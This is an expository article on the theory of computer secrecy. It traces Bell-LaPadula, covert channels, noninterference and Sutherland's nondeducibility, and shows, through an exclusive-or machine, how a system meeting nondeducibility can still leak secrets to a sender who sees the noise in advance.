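# Nondeducibility and its failure when users can act on what they see

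## Why did unpredictable systems need a new definition of secrecy?

David Sutherland proposed nondeducibility in 1986 as a definition of secrecy for computer systems. It applies to a system with a high side whose activity must be kept secret from a low side. Information may flow from low to high but not back. Roughly, the system is secure if the low side can't use what it observes to rule out anything the high side might have done. Four years later, Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson described a system that satisfies this definition but still passes secrets to the low side at full speed, because the high side can look at outputs before it chooses its inputs. Both the definition and its failure grew out of a problem that computer security researchers had worked on since the 1970s, which was how to define secrecy for a machine that many people share, and then for one whose behaviour nobody can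 fully predict.

### One machine, several clearances

Early computers ran users' programs one after another. Time-sharing systems, which spread during the 1960s, let several people use one machine at once, so one person's data sat in main memory alongside another person's running program. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the American military's concern with computer security to this change. Armed forces mark documents unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and give their staff clearances to match. A machine that serves people with different clearances at the same time needs *multilevel security*, which means that users may learn only information at or below their own level.

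In 1970 a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation proposed labelling users, terminals and files much as offices labelled paper documents. Two years later a panel under the consultant James Anderson concluded that no existing system could do this safely. Every attempt by a team to get round a system's controls had succeeded. The panel estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year.

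David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the Mitre Corporation, gave the policy what became its standard mathematical form. Their model has two main rules, which Rushby (1986) restates in state-machine notation in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*. Users may read a file only if their clearance is at least as high as the file's classification, and a program working at a given level may write only to files at that level or higher.

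Paper offices had managed without stating the second rule because they trusted an officer with a top-secret clearance not to copy top-secret pages into an unclassified folder. Nobody can extend that trust to every program the officer runs. A *Trojan horse* is a hostile program that does its advertised job, such as editing text, while using its user's clearance to leak secrets. Checking every program for hidden behavior would be hopeless. The second rule makes such checks unnecessary, at least for plain copying, because the system refuses the write whichever program attempts it. Real systems needed exceptions, as MacKenzie and Pottinger explain. A print spooler that handles jobs of every level has to write down to work, so designers exempted such programs and then had to show separately that they could be trusted.

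### What the access rules miss

Jonathan Millen had just finished proving that an experimental system at Mitre obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model when its designer mentioned that a high program could signal to a low one by using up the disk quota. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls finding this "profoundly disturbing". A Trojan horse running at the high level reads a secret file, which it is allowed to do. It then sends a 1 by filling the remaining disk space with junk at its own level, or a 0 by leaving the space free. At agreed times, a cooperating low program tries to create a small file and records whether the system refuses. This leaks the secret one bit at a time without breaking either of the model's rules, since the low program never reads a high file and the high program never writes to a low one.

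A path of this sort is a *covert channel*. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) introduced the term for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on system load. Later writers widened it to include cases like the disk quota. Covert channels tend to be slow, but Millen points out that the most valuable thing on a machine may be a 512-bit encryption key, which a channel carrying one bit per second delivers in under nine minutes. He also reports that when people at a workshop wondered whether anyone had ever really exploited a covert channel, Bob Morris said yes.

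Designers could block the quota channel by giving each level its own disk space, but two programs always share something else, and blocking each shared thing reduces performance. Even the error message that denies access to a file carries information, as Millen notes in *Covert Channel Capacity*. Designers lacked a statement of the goal, because the Bell-LaPadula model describes a mechanism for protecting files without defining what it means for no information to flow. Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* compare this to defining secure encryption as one particular algorithm. The model also gives "read" and "write" no fixed meaning. McLean observes in *Security Models and Information Flow* that if an analyst interprets "read" as a relation that never holds between any program and any file, the model permits every flow.

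### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, at SRI International, began from what the low side sees and left the files out of it. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, treat the system as a state machine. Users issue commands, each command moves the machine to a new state, and each state determines what each user sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users, in order. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with every high command struck out, and let out(*w*) be what the low user sees after the machine has processed *w*. The high side does not interfere with the low side if

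out(*w*) = out(purge(*w*)) for every sequence *w*.

The condition is that deleting the high inputs must not change the low outputs. With more than two levels, it must hold between the users at or above any level and the users at or below any lower one. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) says that low users who issue a command and look at the result are performing an experiment on what has happened in the machine so far. The machine is secure if no such experiment can distinguish the real history from the same history with the high inputs deleted.

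Here is a program that passes, adapted from the Purdue slides. The variable *x* is 0 unless the high user enters something else.

```
read x from high, y from low
if x > 0 then z := y + y, else z := 2 * y
show z to low
```

Suppose the high user enters 7 and the low user enters 5. The low user sees 10. Strike out the high input, and *x* stays at 0, the program takes the other branch, and the low user sees 10 again. The secret steers the computation without leaving any trace in the result. Now change one character:

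```
read x from high, y from low
if x > 0 then z := y + y, else z := 3 * y
show z to low
```

With the same inputs, the low user sees 10 before the deletion and 15 after it, so this program fails. If the low user had entered 0, both branches would have given 0 and the program would have seemed to pass. But the definition covers every sequence of inputs, so a program fails if even one sequence does.

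The disk quota fails noninterference in the same way. Without the high program's junk files, the system grants the low program's request to create a file, which it had refused before. Noninterference catches this without a rule about disks, but only if the analyst counted the refusal among the low user's outputs, a condition the Purdue slides also mention. Similarly, a proof of noninterference doesn't cover response times if the model of the machine omits them. Because the definition compares two executions, a guard program that watches a single execution and stops forbidden actions cannot enforce it, though such a guard can enforce the Bell-LaPadula rules.

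### When the same inputs give different outputs

All of this depends on out(*w*) being a function, so that each sequence of inputs produces only one output. McLean lists this determinism among the assumptions that noninterference depends on. A *nondeterministic* system can respond in more than one way to the same inputs. Some systems, such as a network that loses messages or a program that draws random numbers, are nondeterministic because they involve real chance. Others are nondeterministic only in their specifications. For example, a specification may allow the machine to assign any free block of memory, and an analyst who works from it has to treat every choice as possible. Working from the specification was normal in the 1980s. MacKenzie and Pottinger record that even the highest rating in the US Department of Defense's evaluation criteria required a proof about the specification and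 not about the finished code.

The problem appears in a small machine where a high user and a low user share a printer. At each clock tick, the machine shows the high user whether the printer is *ready* or *jammed*, which nothing anyone types can affect. The high user then sends a job or does nothing. Finally, the low user's screen shows *free* if the printer is ready and the high user has sent no job, and *busy* otherwise.

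The result of the deletion test can depend on whether the printer happens to be jammed. In a single tick, the high user sends a job and the low user sees *busy*. The test deletes the job and runs the machine again. If the printer is jammed this time, the low user sees *busy* again and the machine seems to pass. If the printer is ready, the low user sees *free* and the machine seems to fail.

Suppose the low screen instead shows only whether the printer is jammed, regardless of what the high user does. This version leaks nothing about the high user, but its outputs can still differ between the two runs, because the printer could be jammed in the run with the job and ready in the run without it. Neither a difference nor a match between two runs now shows whether the high input affects the low output.

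Comparing whole sets of possible outputs seems a natural solution. On the first machine, *busy* is the only possible output when there is a job, but both *busy* and *free* are possible when there is none. The sets differ, so the machine correctly fails the test. The harmless machine passes because the low user may see either report whatever the high user does. Daryl McCullough's generalisation of noninterference, in McLean's account, takes a similar approach. For any execution the system allows, and any addition or removal of high inputs, the system must also allow an execution that has the altered inputs and otherwise differs from the original only in what the high side sees. Sutherland's nondeducibility starts from the low side's observations instead.

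Unpredictability can also come from other people, and noninterference then has a different fault. Millen describes a machine with two states, 0 and 1, and three users, each of whom has a single command that flips the state. Everyone can see the state. One flip by the high user turns 0 into 1, and deleting that flip leaves 0, so the machine fails the noninterference test. But if the third user's number of flips is equally likely to be odd or even, and the low user neither sees nor controls those flips, then the low user is equally likely to find 0 or 1 whatever the high user did, and so learns nothing about the high user's actions. Millen calls noninterference "pessimistic" because it in effect assumes that a spy may know or control everybody else's inputs. That seems a sensible precaution when the third party is a person who might be helping the spy, but it is harder to defend when the third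 party is noise in the hardware.

### Runs, views, clocks and strategies

Definitions for nondeterministic systems need a few more terms than the deletion test did, and the first printer machine has an example of each. Here are three of its ticks.

| Tick | High user sees | High user enters | Low user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ready | job | busy |
| 2 | jammed | nothing | busy |
| 3 | ready | nothing | free |

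The whole table is a *run*, one complete execution with both sides' inputs and outputs in order. The last column is the *low view*, everything the low side has observed and done so far, though on this machine the low user only watches. Several runs can share one view. The low user would have seen the same three words if the printer had been ready at the second tick and the high user had sent another job. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill (2018) define an agent as knowing a fact when that fact holds in every situation that would look the same to the agent. By this definition, the low user knows that no job came at the third tick, because *free* never appears when a job comes, but does not know whether one came at the first or the second.

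The low user also knows that exactly three ticks have passed. A system is *synchronous* if every agent can tell the time in this way, so that two situations that look alike to an agent always occur at the same tick. If the low user had no clock and noticed only changes on the screen, the view would shrink to *busy*, then *free*, and a busy spell of two ticks would look the same as one of twenty. A Trojan horse could not then signal through the length of the busy spell. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, therefore assume a clock that all agents share, so that their analysis can cover timing attacks.

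The high user sees the state of the printer before deciding what to do. A *strategy* is a rule that determines an agent's next input from what the agent has seen and done so far. A list of inputs fixed before the first tick, such as "job, nothing, nothing", is a *blind* strategy because it ignores everything on the screen. "Send a job whenever the printer is ready" depends on what the high user sees, so the inputs change from run to run with the printer's jams, while the low user sees *busy* at every tick. An analyst can therefore describe what the high user did by the list of inputs or by the strategy that produced them, and on a machine that makes unpredictable choices, the same strategy can produce many different lists.

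## What exactly does nondeducibility require?

Sutherland published the definition in *A Model of Information*, in NIST's *Proceedings of the 9th National Computer Security Conference* (1986). The paper is hard to find. Purdue University's reading list marks it "Not available online", although NIST lists a scan of the whole volume. The definition below follows close restatements, which are easier to find. Halpern and O'Neill restate it in terms of possible worlds, as does *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, an older set of lecture slides from Purdue University. McLean replaces Sutherland's model theory with probabilities and notes that the two versions are equivalent.

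### Worlds and information functions

The model starts with a set *W* of possible worlds. For a computer system, each world is one complete run, meaning a starting state and everything that happens afterwards. An *information function* assigns a value to each world. Let *g*(*w*) be the information the low side has in world *w*, and let *h*(*w*) be the information about the high side that must stay secret. These values can be anything from a single bit to the full record of a session.

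If the low side knows nothing about the current world, it has to allow for every world in *W*. Learning that *g* has the value *x* leaves only the worlds where *g* is *x*. In Sutherland's sense, information has flowed if this rules out any value that *h* takes in *W*. Otherwise, the low side has learned nothing about *h*.

Naumov (2013), in *R.E. Axiomatization of Conditional Independence*, uses the area and perimeter of a triangle as an example. Someone who knows only that the perimeter is 12 centimetres can't work out the area, but can rule out an area of 7 square centimetres or more, because the largest triangle with that perimeter is equilateral and covers about 6.9. Information flows between perimeter and area even though neither determines the other.

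In symbols, there is no flow between *g* and *h* if

for all worlds *w* and *w′* there is a world *w″* with *g*(*w″*) = *g*(*w*) and *h*(*w″*) = *h*(*w′*).

Nondeducibility requires that, for any worlds *w* and *w′*, some world combines the low side's information *g*(*w*) with the high secret *h*(*w′*). In other words, every value of *g* must occur together with every value of *h* in some world. The older Purdue slides state the condition as a requirement that the function taking *w* to the pair (*g*(*w*), *h*(*w*)) be onto. A small system can be checked by hand with a grid that has a row for each value of *g*, a column for each value of *h*, and a cross wherever some world has that combination. An empty cell means that the low side can rule out that column's value of *h* when it has that row's value of *g*.

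Two four-world systems show the difference. Both contain a secret bit *s* and a hidden coin *c*. In the first, the observer sees the value of "*s* and *c*", which is 1 only if both are 1.

| World | *s* | *c* | Observer sees *s* and *c* | Values of *s* still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In three worlds out of four, the observer sees 0 and can't exclude either value of the secret. In the fourth, the observer sees 1 and knows that *s* is 1. The system fails because the observer never sees 1 when the secret is 0. It fails even though the observer usually deduces nothing, because the definition covers every world.

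The second program in the previous section, which gives 2*y* if *x* is positive and 3*y* otherwise, behaves in much the same way if *x* and *y* are both secret whole numbers. A low user who sees 6 can't tell whether *x* was positive and *y* was 3, or *x* was not positive and *y* was 2. But 10 isn't a multiple of 3, so a low user who sees 10 knows that *x* was positive.

In the second four-world system, the observer sees *s* xor *c* (exclusive-or), which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1.

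| World | *s* | *c* | Observer sees *s* xor *c* | Values of *s* still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |

All four combinations of screen and secret occur, so the observer can never deduce *s*. A stream cipher hides a message this way, with *s* as a bit of the message and *c* as a bit of the key. The table would be the same if the coin nearly always came up 0, because nondeducibility is *possibilistic*, meaning it depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. Shannon's older definition of secrecy for ciphers, which Halpern and O'Neill compare with Sutherland's, is stricter because it requires that seeing the encrypted text not change the probability of any message.

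The second system is safe only for this secret and this observer. An observer who also learns *c* can work out *s*. The system doesn't protect *s* and *c* as a pair either, since an observer who sees 1 can rule out both being 0. Naumov gives a larger example of the same problem, with four secret integers whose sum is even. Any value of the first is compatible with any value of the second, but for someone who knows the third and fourth, the first reveals whether the second is odd or even. Purdue's later slides give an example in which two outputs are harmless separately but reveal a secret together. If *x* and *y* are both secret, publishing only *x* + *y* or only *x* − *y* rules out no value of *x*, but publishing both reveals *x*, because they add up to 2*x*.

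An analyst therefore can't certify a system by checking each output or each secret separately. The analyst must put everything the low side has into a single *g*, and everything that needs protection as a whole into a single *h*.

### Nondeducibility on inputs

To apply this to a computer system, the analyst has to decide what *g* and *h* are. A password check, another of Purdue's examples, shows why *g* should include what the low user types as well as what the low user sees. The high side holds a password, the low user enters a guess, and the machine reports whether the two match. If *g* contains only the report, the check satisfies nondeducibility, because the guess could have been anything and "no match" is therefore compatible with every password. But the low user knows the guess. If *g* also includes the guess, "no match" after a guess of 1234 rules out 1234, and the check fails. Every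 useful password check fails nondeducibility in this way. The definition has no exception for leaks that are small or that the designers accept.

On the high side, the usual choice for *h* is the list of high inputs. This follows the tradition of noninterference, which, as the older Purdue slides point out, rests on an assumption that the system holds no sensitive information when it starts. Secrets then enter only through the commands that users give, and protecting the commands protects the secrets. The resulting condition is *nondeducibility on inputs*. van der Meyden and Zhang (2008), in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, call it a commonly used special case of Sutherland's definition and state it in roughly these terms:

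For every low view β that can occur and every sequence α of high inputs, some run has low view β and high inputs α.

The first printer machine from the previous section fails because *free* never occurs with a job, which leaves one cell of the grid empty. The harmless version, whose low screen shows only jams, has no empty cell and passes. Nondeducibility on inputs therefore correctly classifies both machines on which the deletion test failed.

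On a synchronous system, a low user who has counted three ticks can rule out every list of high inputs that doesn't have exactly three entries, but this is not a failure of secrecy. Halpern and O'Neill show that such a system can't meet the simplest form of the requirement, that the low user must always consider every high state possible, because a high state that arises only at tick 5 is impossible at tick 3. So they compare only moments with the same clock reading. A low view of three ticks then has to be compatible with every list of three high inputs, where "nothing" counts as an input. Sutherland's version, as McLean describes it, records the order in which values change but not how long each value lasts, so it misses signals sent through the length of a delay.

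For deterministic systems with one high user and one low user, nondeducibility on inputs and noninterference are equivalent, provided that the machine accepts every input. Purdue's slides give the argument. If the system satisfies noninterference, its low outputs depend only on its low inputs. Any list of high inputs can therefore be combined with the low inputs from any low view to produce a run with that same view, as nondeducibility on inputs requires. Conversely, if the system satisfies nondeducibility on inputs, the low view of any run must be compatible with an absence of high inputs. A deterministic machine has only one run with those low inputs and no high ones, which is the original run with the high inputs deleted. Deleting them therefore leaves the low view unchanged, as noninterference requires.

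With a third user, a system can satisfy nondeducibility but fail noninterference. In the older slides' example, one high user types a message, a second high user supplies a random string, and the low user sees the xor of the two. Deleting the message changes what the low user sees, so the system fails noninterference. The slides class it as secure under nondeducibility, which is correct if *h* is either the message or the random string alone, but wrong if *h* is both together, for the same reason that the pair *s* and *c* was unsafe above. Millen's three-user machine likewise satisfies nondeducibility for a low user who looks once, as long as the third user's flips are in neither the low view nor the protected inputs. An analyst who fears that the third user is helping the spy can add that user's flips to *g*, and the machine then fails nondeducibility.

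All of this assumes that the high inputs and outputs are fixed in advance. On a real machine, a terminal changes level when a different person logs in, and a document changes level when an official reclassifies it. I. Sutherland (not David Sutherland), Perlo and Varadarajan extended the definition to cover such changes in *Deducibility security with dynamic level assignments*. Their version can represent a login or a reclassification, but it gives no guidance on doing either safely.

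### Symmetry and McLean's objections

If no information flows from *h* to *g*, then none flows from *g* to *h*, because swapping *w* and *w′* in the condition gives the same condition with *g* and *h* exchanged. In the grid, this amounts to swapping the rows and columns, which neither fills nor empties any cell.

McLean reaches the same result through probabilities. In his version, there is no flow if *p*(*H* | *L*) > 0 for every high value *H* and low value *L* that can each occur. By the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities,

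*p*(*H* | *L*) *p*(*L*) = *p*(*L* | *H*) *p*(*H*),

so if *p*(*H*) and *p*(*L*) are both positive, then *p*(*H* | *L*) is positive exactly when *p*(*L* | *H*) is. Nondeducibility is a form of independence, and independence has no direction. Naumov lists symmetry among four rules from which every general law of this relation between sets of secrets follows. The same four rules govern independence between sets of random variables in probability theory.

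This symmetry looks like a serious fault in a policy that lets information flow upwards. McLean argues that Sutherland defined information *sharing*, not information flow. A symmetric relation suits two separate projects whose staff must learn nothing of each other's work, but it suits a hierarchy less well, because the high side is allowed to know everything about the low side. For example, suppose a high audit file records each command a low user gives. A low user who has just typed "print" knows that the file contains "print". If *h* includes the file, the system fails nondeducibility, although no information has flowed downwards.

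Taking *h* to be the high inputs avoids this, since the audit file is an output. McLean has a second example for which that choice is no help. A low user enters a number from some set. The system shows it to a high user, who must then enter a different number from the same set. The two numbers might serve as unique identifiers. With the set {1, 2, 3}, nine pairs of low and high entries are conceivable and only six can occur. A low user who enters 2 can rule out 2 as the high input, so the system fails nondeducibility on inputs. (McLean's text names the high *output* port at this point. But that port echoes the low user's number and so always equals it. The example needs the high *input* port.)

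McLean calls this system intuitively secure because the only real flow is from the low user to the high user. The low user ends up knowing a fact about the high input, but made that fact true by typing 2. The low user's view would have been the same whichever permitted number the high user entered, so a Trojan horse on the high side could not use the system to send anything. If the purpose of the definition is to stop Trojan horses, McLean is right that it rejects a harmless system. Someone who reads secrecy literally, as a ban on the low side's knowing anything about high inputs, can accept the rejection.

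One reply is to apply nondeducibility only to *input-total* systems, which accept any input at any time. van der Meyden and Zhang note that the systems in this literature are generally input-total, and their own definition assumes this because it covers every sequence of high inputs. The restriction has a practical basis, since a machine can't physically prevent a high user from typing 2. It can only refuse the 2 and ask again. If the model includes refused entries, and the low user doesn't see the refusals, then all nine pairs of low entry and first high entry can occur and the system satisfies nondeducibility. The identifier that the machine finally accepts still differs from the low user's number, but nondeducibility on inputs doesn't protect that identifier, because the machine derives it from both users' entries. McLean knew of this reply and accepted that there may be good grounds for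 studying only input-total systems, but he thought a theory of information flow should not impose the restriction just because it can't distinguish upward flows from downward ones.

Halpern and O'Neill answer the more general complaint about symmetry. They use *f* to pick out the part of the high agent's state that needs protection, and require that the low agent can never rule out any value of *f*. The relation between *f* and the low view is necessarily still symmetric. But *f* covers only part of what the high agent knows, so the symmetry no longer requires the low agent's activity to be secret from the high agent.

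In a simple example, the low user types a bit, a machine displays it to the high user, and the high user then types a bit, *f*, that has no effect on anything. All four combinations of low bit and high bit are possible, so the low user can deduce nothing about *f*. By symmetry, someone who knew only *f* could deduce nothing about the low user's bit. The high user does know the low bit, having seen it on the screen.

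This seems a good answer for auditing and for any other case where the high side reads what the low side does. It doesn't work for the unique identifiers, because there the protected item is the high user's entry itself. For those, an analyst would need either input totality or another of Halpern and O'Neill's devices, the *allowability function*, which lists in advance what the low agent may rule out. They introduced it to deal with clocks, but it could also record that the low user may exclude the number he or she has just typed. The analyst would then be specifying the direction of flow manually, so McLean's point about the bare definition would still hold.

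McLean's own remedy was to bring in time. He requires that

*p*(*L*ₜ | past of *H* and past of *L*) = *p*(*L*ₜ | past of *L*),

where *L*ₜ is the state of the low side at time *t*. What the high side has held in the past must add nothing to what the low side's own past shows about the low side's present. High values may still depend on earlier low ones, so ordinary auditing passes. The condition also takes in likelihoods, which nondeducibility leaves out. But McLean found a difficulty here as well. Suppose that a careful designer, worried that low users might crash the machine before it has logged their work, has it write every low value to the high audit file *first*. The audit file then predicts what will appear in the low file, although it isn't the cause. McLean concludes that a real breach needs a causal connection in addition to a statistical one, and he leaves open whether complete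 histories of both sides are always enough to tell the two apart.

### Secrets that nobody typed in

Protecting only high inputs has a drawback, which McLean also pointed out. Some systems produce secrets from material that isn't secret. A key generator turns a low-level seed into a cryptographic key, which is a high output, and the system may have no high inputs. In that case, it would satisfy both noninterference and nondeducibility on inputs even if someone attached a second channel that copied every key to a low screen, because there would be no high input for the low side to learn about. McLean credits the example to Robert Morris and gives more ordinary ones, such as market analysis, where the value of the result comes from the computing time spent on it. The developers of a secure system called LOCK took the problem seriously enough to add a separate access control model to their noninterference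 model.

An obvious repair is to put everything about the high side, including its outputs, into *h*. The requirement then becomes *separability*, under which every possible low view is compatible with every possible high view, as if the two sides were using separate machines. Halpern and O'Neill show that, on systems with a shared clock, separability is essentially their definition of secrecy for one agent with respect to another. Separability protects the key, but it also prevents the high side from reading anything the low side does, which the policy was meant to allow.

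To compare the choices, take a machine that draws a key at random and shows the high user both the key and whatever the low user types. The high user can type anything, but this input has no effect. The machine is harmless if the low screen stays blank and plainly insecure if the low screen displays the key.

| What *h* contains | Low screen blank | Low screen shows the key |
|---|---|---|
| High inputs only | passes | passes |
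| Everything the high user types and sees | fails | fails |
| High inputs and the key | passes | fails |

Only the last row gives the right answer in both columns, and it requires the analyst to decide beforehand which outputs are secret. Even then, the key must be random. In McLean's original example, the machine computes the key from a low seed, so a low user who knows both the seed and the program can work out the key without any leak. The machine with the blank screen would then fail too. McLean's solution is to treat the key-generating program as a high input, so that the low side doesn't know which program ran. If a channel copied keys to the low screen, a low user could rule out every program that gives a different key for the same seed, so protecting high inputs is again enough to protect the key.

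McCullough's *generalized noninterference* also fits Sutherland's scheme. It requires the low view to remain possible after any change to the high inputs, and repeated changes can turn any list of high inputs into any other. On an input-total system with a shared clock, it is therefore equivalent to nondeducibility on inputs. Without a clock it is stricter, because it also fixes where the high inputs fall among the low events. Neither property protects generated keys. McLean describes two extensions that cover high outputs, one by Guttman and Nadel and one that he wrote with Meadows, and finds that both reject the harmless machine that writes its audit file first.

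McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* later gave these possibilistic properties a common form. Each corresponds to a way of combining two runs into a new one, and a system has the property if it always allows the new run. For separability, the new run takes all the high events from one run and all the low events from the other. For generalized noninterference, it takes only the high inputs from the first run, and the high outputs are unconstrained. The two original runs and the new one correspond to *w*, *w′* and *w″* in Sutherland's condition.

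Because the definition leaves the high outputs free, an analyst can show that a low view is compatible with "job, nothing, job" by pointing to any run with those inputs, even one in which the high user saw something quite different on the screen. A user who was choosing each input in response to the screen might not have made the same choices in that run, but this doesn't matter under the definition. Wittbold and Johnson's nondeducibility on strategies instead compares the rules by which the high side chooses its inputs.

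## How can a system that satisfies nondeducibility hand over its secrets?

A machine can satisfy nondeducibility on inputs, which keeps low users from learning anything about what high users typed, and still let a Trojan horse send messages to the low side. Wittbold and Johnson showed this in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems* (1990). Hiding the high inputs might seem to be enough, since high users can affect the machine only by typing. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, point out that this reasoning conflates two requirements: that low outputs be consistent with all possible high inputs, and that high users be unable to send messages to low users. If a machine accepts any input, meeting the second requirement also means meeting the first, because if some low output never occurred with some high input, high users could signal by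 entering or avoiding that input.

### The exclusive-or machine

Halpern and O'Neill give a simplified version of Wittbold and Johnson's machine that handles only single bits. At each tick of the clock, the machine picks 0 or 1 unpredictably and shows that bit to the high user. At the next tick, the high user enters a bit, and the low user's screen shows the exclusive-or of the displayed bit and the entered one. If *y* is the displayed bit and *a* is the high input that follows it, the low user sees *y* xor *a*. (At the very first tick there is no earlier bit to combine, so the low screen just shows 0.)

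O’Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, write the machine as a short program. In slightly simplified form, it is this loop:

```
repeat forever
    y := 0 or 1, chosen unpredictably
    show y to high
    read a from high
    show y xor a to low
```

One round of the loop can go in four ways.

| Displayed bit *y* | High input *a* | Low user sees *y* xor *a* |
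|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A low user who sees 0 can't tell whether the high user entered 0 after a displayed 0 or entered 1 after a displayed 1. Seeing 1 is equally uninformative. The arithmetic is the same as in the previous section's stream cipher, with the high input as the message bit and the displayed bit as the key.

The same holds for runs of any length. Take any low view *l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₙ and any list of high inputs *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ. Nondeducibility on inputs requires a run that contains both. Suppose that before each input *a*ₖ the machine displays

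*y*ₖ = *l*ₖ xor *a*ₖ.

The machine can display any sequence of bits, so this run is possible. The low user then sees *y*ₖ xor *a*ₖ, which equals *l*ₖ xor *a*ₖ xor *a*ₖ. Applying xor with *a*ₖ twice leaves a bit unchanged, so the low user sees *l*ₖ, as required.

For example, the low view 1011 is compatible with the high inputs 0000, because the machine may have displayed 1011, and with 1111, because it may have displayed 0100. Over four rounds there are 16 low views and 16 lists of high inputs, and each of the 256 combinations occurs in exactly one run, so Sutherland's grid has no empty cell. Halpern and O'Neill give this argument for generalized noninterference, which is equivalent to nondeducibility on this machine.

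### Sending a message

The high user sees *y* before choosing *a*. To send a bit *x*, the high user enters *x* xor *y*. The low user then sees

*y* xor (*x* xor *y*) = *x*.

The unpredictable bit cancels out. In the following run, a Trojan horse on the high side sends 1011 while the machine happens to display 0110.

| Round | Bit to send | Displayed bit | High input | Low user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
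| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Trojan horse enters 1101, and the low user reads 1011 directly from the screen. If the machine had displayed 1100 instead, the Trojan horse would have entered 0111 and the low user would still have read 1011. The low screen shows one bit per round, and the Trojan horse controls each bit, so no scheme using only this screen could be faster or more accurate.

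The high inputs stay secret even from a low user who knows the Trojan horse's rule and has read the whole message. The view 1011 could have come from the inputs 1101, 0111 or any of the other fourteen lists, depending on what the machine displayed. Nondeducibility on inputs protects these inputs but not the message. O'Neill and colleagues stress that their program never takes in the secret, either as the starting value of a variable or as an input on any channel. The Trojan horse got the secret elsewhere, perhaps from a file it was allowed to read. It enters only a scrambled version, and the machine unscrambles each bit on the way to the low screen.

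Cassez and colleagues reduce the example to a small state machine that carries one bit. The machine first moves unpredictably to one of two states. The high side sees 0 in one state and 1 in the other, while the low side sees the same thing in both. The high side then takes action 0 or 1, and the low side's next observation is the exclusive-or of that action and what the high side saw. To send a 1, the high side takes action 1 if it sees 0, and action 0 if it sees 1. Either way, the low side observes 1. (They write that the low side observes 0 in this case, which must be a slip, since their next sentence has it observing whichever bit the high side sends.) Repeating the structure lets the high side send a message of any length. The sender needs to be able to tell apart two states that look identical to the low side.

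Wittbold and Johnson's own example was also a state machine. Clark and Hunt describe it as synchronous and nondeterministic. They credit the program version to O'Neill and colleagues, who call the original an insecure one-time pad. Halpern and O'Neill's simplification keeps the clock but drops the internal states, describing the machine only by the inputs and outputs in its runs. The original was also more closely related to the problem of connecting one secure system to another, which the simplified versions give less attention to. Sandhu (1991), in *Report on the Computer Security Foundations Workshop III*, records a talk that Millen gave in June 1990, a few weeks after the paper appeared. In Sandhu's summary, Wittbold and Johnson had shown that a Trojan horse can defeat a system that satisfies nondeducibility but is not "hookup" secure, meaning that it can lose its security when connected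 to something else.

The exclusive-or machine fits that description if the Trojan horse counts as a second machine attached to the high side. Clark and Hunt write the Trojan horse as a separate program, a loop that reads each displayed bit and returns its exclusive-or with the next bit of the message. When connected, the two programs print the message on the low screen.

### Why the sender has to look first

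Suppose instead that the Trojan horse uses a blind strategy and enters the inputs 1011 whatever the machine displays. If the machine displays 0110, the low user sees 1101, and if it displays 1100, the low user sees 0111. Any of the 16 low views can occur, and the same is true for every other fixed list of inputs. The Trojan horse therefore cannot control what the low user sees.

Only four fixed rules are available to a sender in a single round, which makes the difference easy to check.

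| Rule for the high input | Low user sees if the machine displays 0 | Low user sees if the machine displays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always enter 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always enter 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the displayed bit | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the opposite of the displayed bit | 1 | 1 |

The rules "always enter 0" and "always enter 1" are blind to the displayed bit, and under either of them the low user may see 0 or 1. Copying the displayed bit guarantees a 0 on the low screen, and entering its opposite guarantees a 1. A Trojan horse can therefore send a full bit by choosing whether to copy or reverse the displayed bit, although it sends nothing by choosing between the two blind rules.

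Taking probability into account would not by itself fix the definition. Gray and Syverson (1998), in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, analyse a version of the machine in which 0 and 1 are equally likely. For any string of high inputs fixed before the machine starts, every low output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the low outputs carry no information about the string. The machine would therefore also satisfy a stricter definition that compared the exact probabilities of low views, but still only for fixed lists of inputs.

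Gray and Syverson set this machine beside a secure encryption box that performs the same exclusive-or but never shows the random bit to anyone. If the high user ignores the display, the insecure machine behaves exactly like the secure box and can serve for perfect encryption. Clark and Hunt make an even smaller change, which is to move one line of the program:

```
repeat forever
    y := 0 or 1, chosen unpredictably
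    read a from high
    show y to high
    show y xor a to low
```

The high user still learns *y*, but only after entering *a*. The machine draws a new bit for the next round, so the old one is useless by then. This version is secure against every strategy. Yet the displayed bit, the high input and the low output occur in the same four combinations as before. An analyst who listed these combinations without recording the order of events could not tell the leaky program from the safe one.

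This matters because designers often add randomness to systems to slow or block covert channels, as Gray and Syverson note. But a sender who can see the noise in advance can correct for it. Communication engineers had known this for decades. Gray and Syverson, like Clark and Hunt, trace the example to Claude Shannon. His *Channels with Side Information at the Transmitter* (1958) shows, as Clark and Hunt describe it, that giving the sender extra information can increase how much a channel carries. In the exclusive-or machine with equally likely bits, showing *y* to the sender in time raises the rate from zero to one bit per round.

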